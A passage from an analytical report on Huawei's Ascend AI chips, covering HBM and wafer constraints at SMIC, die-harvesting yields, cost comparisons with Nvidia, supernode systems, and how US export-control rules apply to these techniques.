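The reverse is true for decode. The 950PR would need 62 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, so one user would get at most 16 tokens a second, against 40 on the 950DT. Operators usually serve many users in each pass so that one reading of the weights is shared among them, but each user needs a separate KV cache. If each cache takes 1 GB, the 950PR has room for 28 users beside the model and could generate about 350 tokens a second in total. A 950DT with 144 GB has room for 44 users and could generate about 1,200.

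The 950PR therefore suits work with long inputs and short outputs, such as searching documents, sorting messages or answering brief questions about a large body of code. It is a poor fit for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates huge numbers of trial answers. Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models for that reason, and also unsuitable for serving models on a large scale.

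Their objection is weaker if operators use the two chips together, with the 950PR processing the prompt and passing the cache to a 950DT that generates the answer, because prefill then uses no HBM. Nvidia sells a card with nearly the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the 950PR, so a chip with slower memory can make sense even without an HBM shortage. But the more text a model generates, the more 950DTs operators need for each 950PR. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators Huawei would make in 2026 are 950PRs, more than three times the number that Chinese HBM could support. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 include no further chips with slower memory.

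## From working dies to total computing power

Suppose SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for a year to make dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C. With 80 dies of 665 mm² on each wafer, it would start 19.2 million dies. The table shows how many finished packages these would yield, assuming a defect density of 0.5 per cm² and a packaging yield of 75 per cent. In the harvesting column, which uses the illustrative 25-core die from earlier, a die is usable if at least 20 of its cores work.

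| Step | Perfect dies only | With harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Dies started | 19.2 million | 19.2 million |
| Usable dies | 0.69 million (3.6%) | 5.0 million (26%) |
| Pairs sent to packaging | 0.35 million | 2.5 million |
| Working packages | 0.26 million | 1.9 million |
| HBM stacks used, with those lost in failed packages | 2.8 million | 20 million |

Harvesting multiplies output by seven only if Huawei can get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 1.9 million working packages alone would hold 15 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese makers to supply about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per package, that is enough for 250,000 packages, of which about 190,000 would work after packaging failures. Huawei could fill that many packages with perfect dies alone, so harvesting would add no accelerators at this level of memory supply.

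Harvesting partly defective dies does save wafers. Making half a million dies for 250,000 packages would take 14,500 wafers a month if Huawei used only perfect dies and 2,000 if it harvested. SMIC could use the difference for phone chips or other customers. Huawei could also pair its scarce memory with the best dies, which may be one reason degraded Ascends have found few buyers.

### When logic is the scarce input

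Yield engineering raises the number of accelerators only where the supply of logic dies limits production. In the example, a harvested logic wafer gives about ten pairs of dies, which need 84 stacks of HBM. At a 25 per cent yield, one of CXMT's HBM wafers gives about 16 stacks, so each logic wafer needs more than five memory wafers.

That balance can change quickly. If CXMT reached a 50 per cent yield and made 12 million stacks in 2027, the upper end of the earlier estimate, the stacks would fill 1.5 million packages, which would need 3 million logic dies. Making those dies would take 12,000 wafers a month if harvested dies were usable, but 87,000 if every die had to be perfect, which is more than Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's whole advanced capacity to be that year.

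The Ascend 950PR already avoids the HBM shortage by using slower memory, so SMIC's yields do affect how many of them Huawei can sell. Logic may look plentiful in 2026 partly because Huawei already engineers around poor yields. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends this year, 1.07 million of them 950s with 400 mm² dies and the rest 910Cs. If SMIC made all the logic at D = 0.5 and a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would need about 8,000 wafers a month with harvesting, compared with about 43,000 if it used only perfect dies.

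Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to move by 2028, when Nvidia's chips will have nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Huawei could also put more logic beside each memory stack, but it would then need more of SMIC's wafers.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC has

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, presumably meaning millions a year, since 20,000 wafers would yield at most 1.6 million working dies.

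Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives lower numbers. It reports that SMIC aims to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It puts SMIC's total for 22 nm and below at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Some of that comes from older 14 nm lines, which leaves less for advanced chips than Patel and colleagues estimate.

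SMIC's accounts also make the higher figures hard to believe. 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), a Chinese news article, calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer in the third quarter, on 3.03 million wafers. A broker's note, 付 and 王's *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (2026), attributes 78.9 per cent of wafer revenue to 300 mm wafers, or about $2.4 billion. At $10,000 each, 45,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $1.35 billion a quarter, over half of that 300 mm revenue. Yet management credits SMIC's growth mainly to older kinds of chip. SMIC may run fewer advanced wafers than Patel and colleagues think, or charge much less for them, or Huawei may pay for some of them in ways that don't appear as SMIC's sales.

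Some capacity may be outside SMIC. Patel and colleagues say Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools for its own factories, and they cite reporting that these factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware mentions two dedicated plants with unclear ownership.

New capacity also takes a long time to produce accelerators. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its packaging partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC. On that estimate, a chip that ships in December 2026 started in April, when SMIC had fewer machines. The delay probably slows learning too, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change has worked.

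People in the industry disagree about how tight logic supply is. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than design capability. This is compatible with the view that memory is scarcer still, since they compare capacity only with design. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, says the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even inside China, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Глава Huawei*, 2026), but he does not specify which part is short. The logic and memory accounts could both be right, with logic holding back the 950PR and memory holding back the 950DT.

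### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that 1.5 million Ascend chips provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent.

Patel and colleagues' forecast of at most 300,000 Ascends is much lower than Epoch AI's figure, mainly because it leaves out the 950PR and assumes no foreign memory. Only 240,000 of the chips Epoch AI counts use Chinese HBM, which is close to that forecast. Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs if there were enough HBM for all of China's advanced logic dies.

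*华为43%，寒武11%*, a pseudonymous column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives a much higher supply figure. It says SMIC can make at most 2.6 million AI chips a year for all Chinese designers, against demand for 4.2 million. The column gives no source for most of its numbers, and some conflict. It gives Huawei 43 per cent of 70,000 wafers a month, which would be about 30,000, but also says Huawei gets 15,000.

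| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 23 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 0.3 million | 0.24 million | 1% |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 4% |
| 钛媒体, all Chinese designers | 2.6 million | 1.3 million, if each matches an Ascend 950 | 6% |
| Patel and colleagues, no shortage of HBM | 5 million | 4 million | 17% |

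The estimates differ more than fifteenfold, but none brings China near Nvidia's output. In the opening illustration, with unlimited HBM, the 1.9 million harvested packages would be worth about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 6 per cent of Nvidia's total. If SMIC gave Ascend all 60,000 of its assumed advanced wafers a month, the share would be 19 per cent. If it also cut its defect density to 0.1, about that of TSMC's 5 nm process in 2020, the share would reach 57 per cent, but this would leave no wafers for phones and require well over 100 million HBM stacks. Even completely fixing yield would therefore not close the gap in total computing power, because SMIC makes too few wafers and the chips from each wafer provide too little of it.

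How far Huawei trails Nvidia also depends on the measure. H100-equivalents count rated arithmetic, but memory bandwidth limits much of the work of running language models. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei at 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028, compared with about 0.5 per cent and 1 per cent of its arithmetic. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still under a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

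Huawei's reported revenue gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's chip counts. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing revenue by Epoch AI's counts gives $8,000 a chip for 2026 and $9,400 for 2025, less than half the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. The cheaper 950PR lowers the average, and the 2026 figure reflects orders from before the latest price rises. But Huawei may also be making fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

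### What a low yield costs, and who pays

According to the column on 钛媒体, SMIC's manufacturing cost per wafer is 40 to 50 per cent higher than TSMC's. The costs below are for the logic in a two-die package, including the dies lost in failed packages, and assume round numbers of $10,000 for a TSMC 7 nm wafer and $15,000 for SMIC's.

| Process | Usable dies per wafer | Cost per usable die | Logic cost per working package |
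|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, D = 0.5, perfect dies only | 2.9 | $5,200 | $13,900 |
| SMIC, D = 0.5, harvested | 21 | $720 | $1,900 |
| TSMC, D = 0.1, harvested | 61 | $160 | $435 |

SMIC's harvested logic costs $1,900 per accelerator, more than four times as much as TSMC's but still a modest part of the accelerator's price. The memory probably costs more. At $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, the 128 GB in a 910C costs $1,920, or about $2,600 per working package after accounting for failures. Logic and memory together cost $4,500, which leaves room for profit even if Huawei sells the chip for $8,000. Without harvesting, they would cost $16,500, and Huawei would lose money on every chip it sold for $8,000. On a poor process, harvesting may matter most for making the product commercially viable.

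Buyers absorb much of the extra cost because they have few alternatives. Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR's price rose by about 20 per cent because of strong demand. Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The controls help Huawei recover the cost of low yields by keeping out competitors that would hold prices down.

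The state also funds chipmakers. Patel and colleagues say that a national investment fund put $2 billion into CXMT. Outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries supply part of the money for its factories, and 钛媒体 reports that these shareholders include local governments. According to 凤凰网, they were entitled to $223 million of SMIC's $651 million profit in the third quarter.

The price of a wafer doesn't include the value of the other chips SMIC could have made on it. A wafer holds about 460 phone processors of 137 mm², of which about 300 work at a 65 per cent yield. On the assumptions above, the same wafer gives eight harvested accelerators. SMIC has therefore favoured phone chips, but Patel and colleagues think China can spare more wafers for AI because phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy processors made by TSMC.

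### Why SMIC's record results prove little about its 7 nm process

SMIC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, rose from 22.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 29.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. One might expect the margin to fall if SMIC's 7 nm process wasted most of its silicon.

But advanced wafers are a small part of the business. SMIC can process the equivalent of 1.117 million 200 mm wafers a month. Even 60,000 advanced 300 mm wafers a month, each with 2.25 times the area, would be only 12 per cent of that. The company ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity. Depreciation and amortisation make up about 42 per cent of its cost of sales, so full factories raise the margin whatever they make. 付 and 王 report that SMIC moved capacity from chips for phones and cheaper consumer goods to the older kinds of chip that drove its growth.

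SMIC's breakdown of sales by use has no line for AI accelerators. A loss of $100 million a quarter on advanced wafers would lower the company's margin by about three percentage points, but outsiders could not identify it. Net profit is even less informative. It fell 10.6 per cent from the second quarter even though operating profit rose 32.9 per cent, mainly because investment funds that SMIC partly owns lost value.

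Higher prices also help SMIC tolerate poor yields. James (2026) argues in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that American sanctions have given SMIC a captive AI market. That would let SMIC post good financial results at yields that would ruin a foundry with competitors.

### What a working die still lacks

A harvested or stacked SMIC die still has only about half the transistor density of Nvidia's newest chips. Each operation also takes more energy, because larger transistors and longer wires hold more charge that the chip has to move each time a signal switches. The slowest path through a die's circuits limits its clock speed, and sorting dies by speed doesn't raise that limit. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of SMIC's newest process found higher density but still a significant gap in efficiency.

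A designer with plenty of silicon can recover some efficiency by adding cores and running them all at lower voltage. Cutting the voltage by 10 per cent saves 19 per cent of the energy per operation, but the cores also run more slowly, so the design needs more of them. Good foundry yields make this trade easier, but Nvidia can make it too.

Huawei's largest shipping system, the CloudMatrix 384, uses about 2.4 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's comparable 72-chip rack. Tom's Hardware reports that the CloudMatrix delivers roughly 300 petaflops and draws nearly four times as much power as the rack, which Nvidia rates at 180 petaflops in the same 16-bit format. If Nvidia's rack draws 130 kilowatts, each Ascend chip in the CloudMatrix accounts for about 1.35 kilowatts, including its share of the networking. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $700 a year. A Chinese operator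 can afford that for a chip priced at $8,000 or more, provided the grid can supply the site.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei mainly compensates for weak chips by building larger groups of them, which it calls supernodes. The processors in a supernode can read one another's memory directly and act as one computer. In the CloudMatrix 384, which fills 16 racks, all the chips can each send 400 gigabytes a second to the others at the same time. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second.

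The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, should link up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot give all of them full-speed connections, so it arranges them in levels: 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod of 1,024, and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between two halves of the system, which would settle how much this matters.

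This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which include many large language models. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, and spreading the experts over thousands of chips means each chip holds fewer of them. The messages between chips are tiny (Huawei says 96 per cent are two bytes long), so sending many messages quickly matters more than the bandwidth of any one link. The design would do much worse on work that moves large blocks of data between distant chips.

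Larger systems also cost more to build and run because they need more switches and optical modules, which use power and break down. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had manufacturing trouble with a rack of only 72 chips. Every chip in a supernode still needs memory, so linking chips together does not ease the HBM shortage.

Customers are buying them nonetheless. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes built on the 910C. If each has 384 chips, together they hold about 390,000, more than a third of the roughly one million 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will have made by the end of the year.

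### The roadmap changes of September 2026

In September 2025 Huawei announced three series of Ascend chips for the following three years, the 950, 960 and 970. A year later it moved up some of the dates. The 960DT, which has fast memory, should now be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier. The 970 is still due in 2028, and the 980 is due in 2029, according to 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*.

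The change narrows the gap per chip. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit arithmetic to grow from 6.75 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, when Huawei's best chip would still be the 950, at 2 petaflops. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports that the 960DT reaches 4 petaflops, which would cut the lead to about nine times for most of that year. However, "ready" may not mean available in large volumes. Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR in January 2026 but, according to Tom's Hardware, expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year.

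If HBM remains the scarce part, replacing the 96 GB version of the 950DT with the new 960DT would lower Huawei's total computing power. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that a supernode of 4,096 of the new chips will have up to a petabyte of HBM, or about 250 GB per chip. At that capacity, the 960DT provides about 8 trillion 8-bit operations a second per gigabyte of memory, compared with 7 trillion for the 144 GB version of the 950DT and more than 10 trillion for the 96 GB version.

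Huawei also cut its largest planned system, the 960 supernode, from 15,488 chips to 4,096. The earlier roadmap scheduled it for the end of 2027. The smaller version reaches 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in 8-bit arithmetic, the same as 8,192 of the older 950 chips. 董, in *华为全联接大会*, gives third- and fourth-quarter 2027 dates for its air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions, and also notes that the Atlas 950 on show in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full design. Huawei may have decided that the largest systems were too hard to build or to use well, though it has not said so.

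Huawei's new optical parts address some of the running costs. The 960 supernode uses 5,500 optical engines mounted close to the chips in place of 48,000 plug-in modules. The company says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip, and doubles the time the system runs between failures.

### Running models and training them

The evidence that Ascends work well is strongest for inference, or running a finished model. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and that Alibaba and Tencent offered the model to customers within hours of its release in April 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

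Training is harder because the chips must constantly exchange results. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips.

Training on Ascend chips has progressed since the R2 attempt. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports, based on a Shenzhen government post, that a team including Huawei used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text in pre-training. Pre-training usually runs on far more chips at once, so this run is weak evidence that Ascends can handle it. Huawei says developers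 have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend, but 黄's account doesn't name them or give their sizes.

Huawei's claims about large clusters need to be read with care. At its September conference, the company said that communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. One executive said that Huawei's network lets a 100,000-chip cluster use 35 per cent of its rated computing power instead of 20 per cent, a gain of 1.75 times. Another cited a simulation with a gain of 2.75 times. If communication takes 40 per cent of the time, removing all of it would speed up training by only 1.67 times. A gain of 2.75 times would require communication to take up at least 64 per cent of the time, unless the new system also saved time in some other way. Until a customer publishes results from a real run, 1.75 is the safer figure.

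At 35 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 950DTs would deliver the useful work of about 17,500 H100s running at full speed. Huawei regards clusters of 100,000 chips as standard for training the largest models, and the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill three of them. China's small share of the world's computing power therefore doesn't rule out a large training run there, but DeepSeek's data centre alone would use enough chips to fill one and a half of those clusters.

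## How export rules respond to these techniques

American export rules limit what companies may sell to China or make for Chinese customers, and they don't refer to yield. Some of these limits hinder the techniques described so far, but they don't affect a technique such as harvesting, which needs nothing that a foreign supplier could withhold.

### Thresholds for finished chips

The rules of October 2022 covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the H800 in China, a version of its flagship with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and adopted two measures that are harder to design around.

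Total processing performance (TPP) is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Ascend 950 scores 8,000 in both the 4-bit format, at 2 petaflops, and the 8-bit format, at 1 petaflop. The other measure is performance density, which BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) defines as TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres.

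A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters can ship weaker chips in a lower tier after notifying BIS. This tier starts at a density of 1.6 for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and at 3.2 for those between 1,600 and 2,400. The table applies these tests to Nvidia's H100 and to several weakened or divided versions of it.

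| Chip | TPP | Logic area | Density | Rule for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Licence |
| H100 split into four chiplets in one package | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Licence |
| H100 with 70% of its computing power switched off | 4,750 | 814 mm² | 5.8 | Notification |
| H20, a version that Nvidia made for China | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Below both tiers |
| A quarter of an H100 in its own package | 3,958 | 204 mm² | 19.4 | Licence |
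| A tenth of an H100 in its own package | 1,583 | 81 mm² | 19.4 | Below both tiers |

Splitting a chip into chiplets doesn't help an exporter avoid the controls, because a package's total processing performance (TPP) includes every die in it. Selling the pieces separately doesn't help either unless each has only about a tenth of an H100's TPP. The buyer would then have to link about ten packages to replace one H100, which would use more power and add delay.

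Switching off cores can bring a chip under the export limits. BIS counts the area of the whole die, including the disabled cores, so the chip's performance density falls. However, an 814 mm² die has to lose about 85 per cent of its speed to get below both tiers. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under those limits, but in April 2025 the US government told the company that the chip needed an export licence.

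An exporter might also try to lower the density by adding silicon. BIS counts only dies made on processes with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon, so adding cheap, older silicon doesn't lower the density. Adding advanced silicon would, but a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 mm² of it in total to avoid the lower tier.

The ceiling has since risen. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales (BIS, 2026) covers any chip with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is about twice that of the Ascend 950 and a quarter more than that of the 910C. Washington is therefore now willing to consider licences for chips faster than any Huawei makes.

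BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to Chinese-owned companies outside China, a policy that dates from the 2023 package. Under that package, the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the company operates, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS had to restate this in May 2026 because its earlier retreat from another rule had left companies unsure, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026).

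### Why the thresholds don't reach chips made in China

The Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000 and a performance density of about 10, so an American company would need a licence to sell it to China. But SMIC makes the chip and Huawei sells it within China, so no exporter has to apply for a licence.

The United States claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could breach its rules. The warning may deter buyers outside China, but it cannot stop SMIC from delivering chips to a Chinese data centre.

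Export rules can't block harvesting or spare cores either, because these are design choices that need only a tester and some fuses on the die. The United States can affect chips made in China only through what their makers still buy from abroad: tools, spare parts, servicing, memory and finished dies.

### Memory

BIS introduced the HBM control in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which sets a limit of 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of memory. HBM3E delivers about 1,200 gigabytes a second from a stack of some 125 mm², or nearly 10 gigabytes a second per mm². According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), BIS considers that every HBM stack in production exceeds the limit.

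Phone memory (LPDDR) provides less than 1 gigabyte a second per mm², well under the limit. The rule therefore doesn't block the approach Huawei took with the Ascend 950PR. A lower limit would probably have changed little, since CXMT already makes LPDDR in volume.

The HBM control makes poor packaging yields much more damaging, although it does not address yield directly. When Huawei could buy freely from Samsung, it could pay to replace a stack lost in a failed package. Now lost stacks reduce the number of accelerators it can make.

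The rule does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so a buyer could order a cheap processor with HBM attached and remove the stacks. Epoch AI mentions allegations that two distributors of Samsung's memory have been smuggling HBM to China. It estimates the volume by attributing any revenue above their usual level to smuggled memory. That is weak evidence, since an ordinary rise in business would also raise revenue.

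### Dies made abroad

The simplest way for a Chinese designer to avoid SMIC's low yields is to have a better foundry make the dies, as Huawei did when it obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to close this route. It presumes that any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip.

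이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a Korean electronics newspaper, describes the three ways to overcome that presumption. The US government can approve the designer, a packaging company on an approved list can package the chip and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or the foundry can do the checking itself. Small designers without approved status mostly used the last two. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

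The rule estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of its process and adding up the dies. At 100 million transistors per mm², roughly the density of TSMC's 7 nm generation, a 665 mm² Ascend die has about 66 billion transistors, well over the limit. Switching off cores would not reduce the count. Neither would splitting the die into five 133 mm² chiplets, because the package would still hold 66 billion transistors.

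Five separate packages, each with one of those dies and about 13 billion transistors, would have passed. The rule covers packaging companies as well as foundries because a Chinese packager could otherwise join dies that TSMC had checked and shipped individually.

The 30-billion-transistor limit was also loose enough to be worth exploiting. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so an equally efficient chip with just under 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, nearly three-quarters of the Ascend 950's. That is above the 4,800 threshold, so the chip legally needs a licence. But a foundry that relied on the transistor count alone would not notice, and a front company had every reason not to tell the foundry.

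BIS narrowed the test in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Its official summary says that chip designers in places where AI chips need a licence will have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. (The text calls AI chips "SI" chips, for "super intelligence", after an executive order changed the term.) According to Morrison Foerster, whether the change applies depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

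이 reports that designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, can no longer use the two routes based on checks by the foundry or the packager. Only approved or authorised designers remain eligible. 이 explains that the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to pass.

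The change affects more than AI chips. Xiaomi has designed its own phone processor for TSMC to make. It has about 19 billion transistors, which was well under the limit, but a chip like that now needs a licence unless Xiaomi gains approved status. If such designs moved to SMIC, they would compete with Huawei's Ascend chips for scarce wafers, so the rule could indirectly reduce Huawei's output.

The rule also burdens companies with no link to China. A small designer in Singapore loses the same routes as a front company. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and 이 reports worries that they and Samsung's foundry will lose work. Designers can still apply for approval. BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

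The foundry rule's effect depends on how strictly BIS enforces it. A member of Congress has publicly called on the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The presumption also works only if foundries can find out who really owns their customers.

The November rule also limits renting computing power abroad, which lets Chinese companies avoid the country's chip problem altogether. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt. For comparison, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install come to more than a hundred times the limit.

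### Tools, spare parts and servicing

BIS controls tools for making advanced chips. For logic, it defines these as chips with non-planar transistors or made at 16 or 14 nm or below. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, notes that the December 2024 rule also extended American control over foreign-made products and clarified how software keys are treated, which customers need to unlock software. BIS exempted countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government therefore largely decides what ASML may sell, which is why the reach of the proposed MATCH Act has caused friction.

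A ban on selling machines limits how many wafers a foundry can process in future, but it doesn't affect the machines the foundry already owns, and SMIC has many DUV machines. A ban on maintaining those machines can lower yield, because they drift out of adjustment without spare parts and skilled engineers. In multipatterning, that would cause more defects and slower dies. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip factories in China, but the engineers who know a Dutch or Japanese machine best usually work for the Dutch or Japanese company that made it.

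Harvesting would reduce the damage. In the earlier example of a die with 25 cores, raising the defect density from 0.25 to 0.5 per cm² cuts the number of perfect dies to a fifth but the number of sellable dies only to half. Yield engineering therefore weakens controls on tools and servicing more than it weakens other controls.

The rules have a larger gap for tools that stack and join dies. Epoch AI lists the steps in hybrid bonding, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding, and the status of the equipment used in each.

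| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Cutting it into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
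| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | No |
| Bonding die to wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The polishing machines that prepare the surfaces are also mostly free of controls. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei can bond two layers under the controls but would find it harder to add a third or raise its yields. The point about a third layer makes sense, because two layers can face each other and exchange signals directly through the bond, while signals to a third have to pass through the middle one, which takes many more copper-filled holes. The point about yields is harder to reconcile with the table, because engineers raise bonding yields by inspecting the bonds, and the table lists the inspection equipment as uncontrolled.

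Chinese buyers seem to be using the opening. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding dies to wafers, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Orders from all customers reached a record €250 million that quarter, and unit orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled again in early 2026. This is a noisy signal because Besi also supplies ordinary packaging plants. EV Group, whose machines matter most for LogicFolding, is private and publishes no figures.

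BIS could add bonding machines to its control list, but the main suppliers are Dutch and Austrian, so it would either need their governments' help or face another dispute like the one over ASML. It would also need to move quickly, because buyers stockpiled HBM when they saw controls coming and could do the same with bonding machines, which last for years. Chinese companies are also making their own equipment. Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing has become China's leading maker of polishing machines.

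### The dispute over whether the controls work

Supporters of the controls judge them by quantity and cost. Epoch AI grants that the controls have not stopped Huawei but finds that they have made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive". To supporters, a harvested Ascend with a fifth of its cores disabled, in a package that draws several times as much power as it should for its output, is roughly what the controls were meant to produce. Their best evidence on memory comes from Patel and colleagues, who attribute the limit on Ascend production to the loss of foreign HBM.

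Critics think the controls are creating the industry they were supposed to hold back. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025, and ASML's finance chief says tighter rules would speed up Chinese substitutes. Both companies want to sell to China, but CSIS, which has no such interest, reaches a similar conclusion about chipmaking tools in its analysis of China's localization drive.

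The critics' best evidence is the rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market. Supporters can answer that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls, and that the gains were probably mostly in older equipment. But even with state support for Chinese tools, foundries prefer proven machines when they can get them. The controls took away that choice, which gave Chinese toolmakers demanding customers. Market share alone can't show how much of the rise would have happened without the controls.

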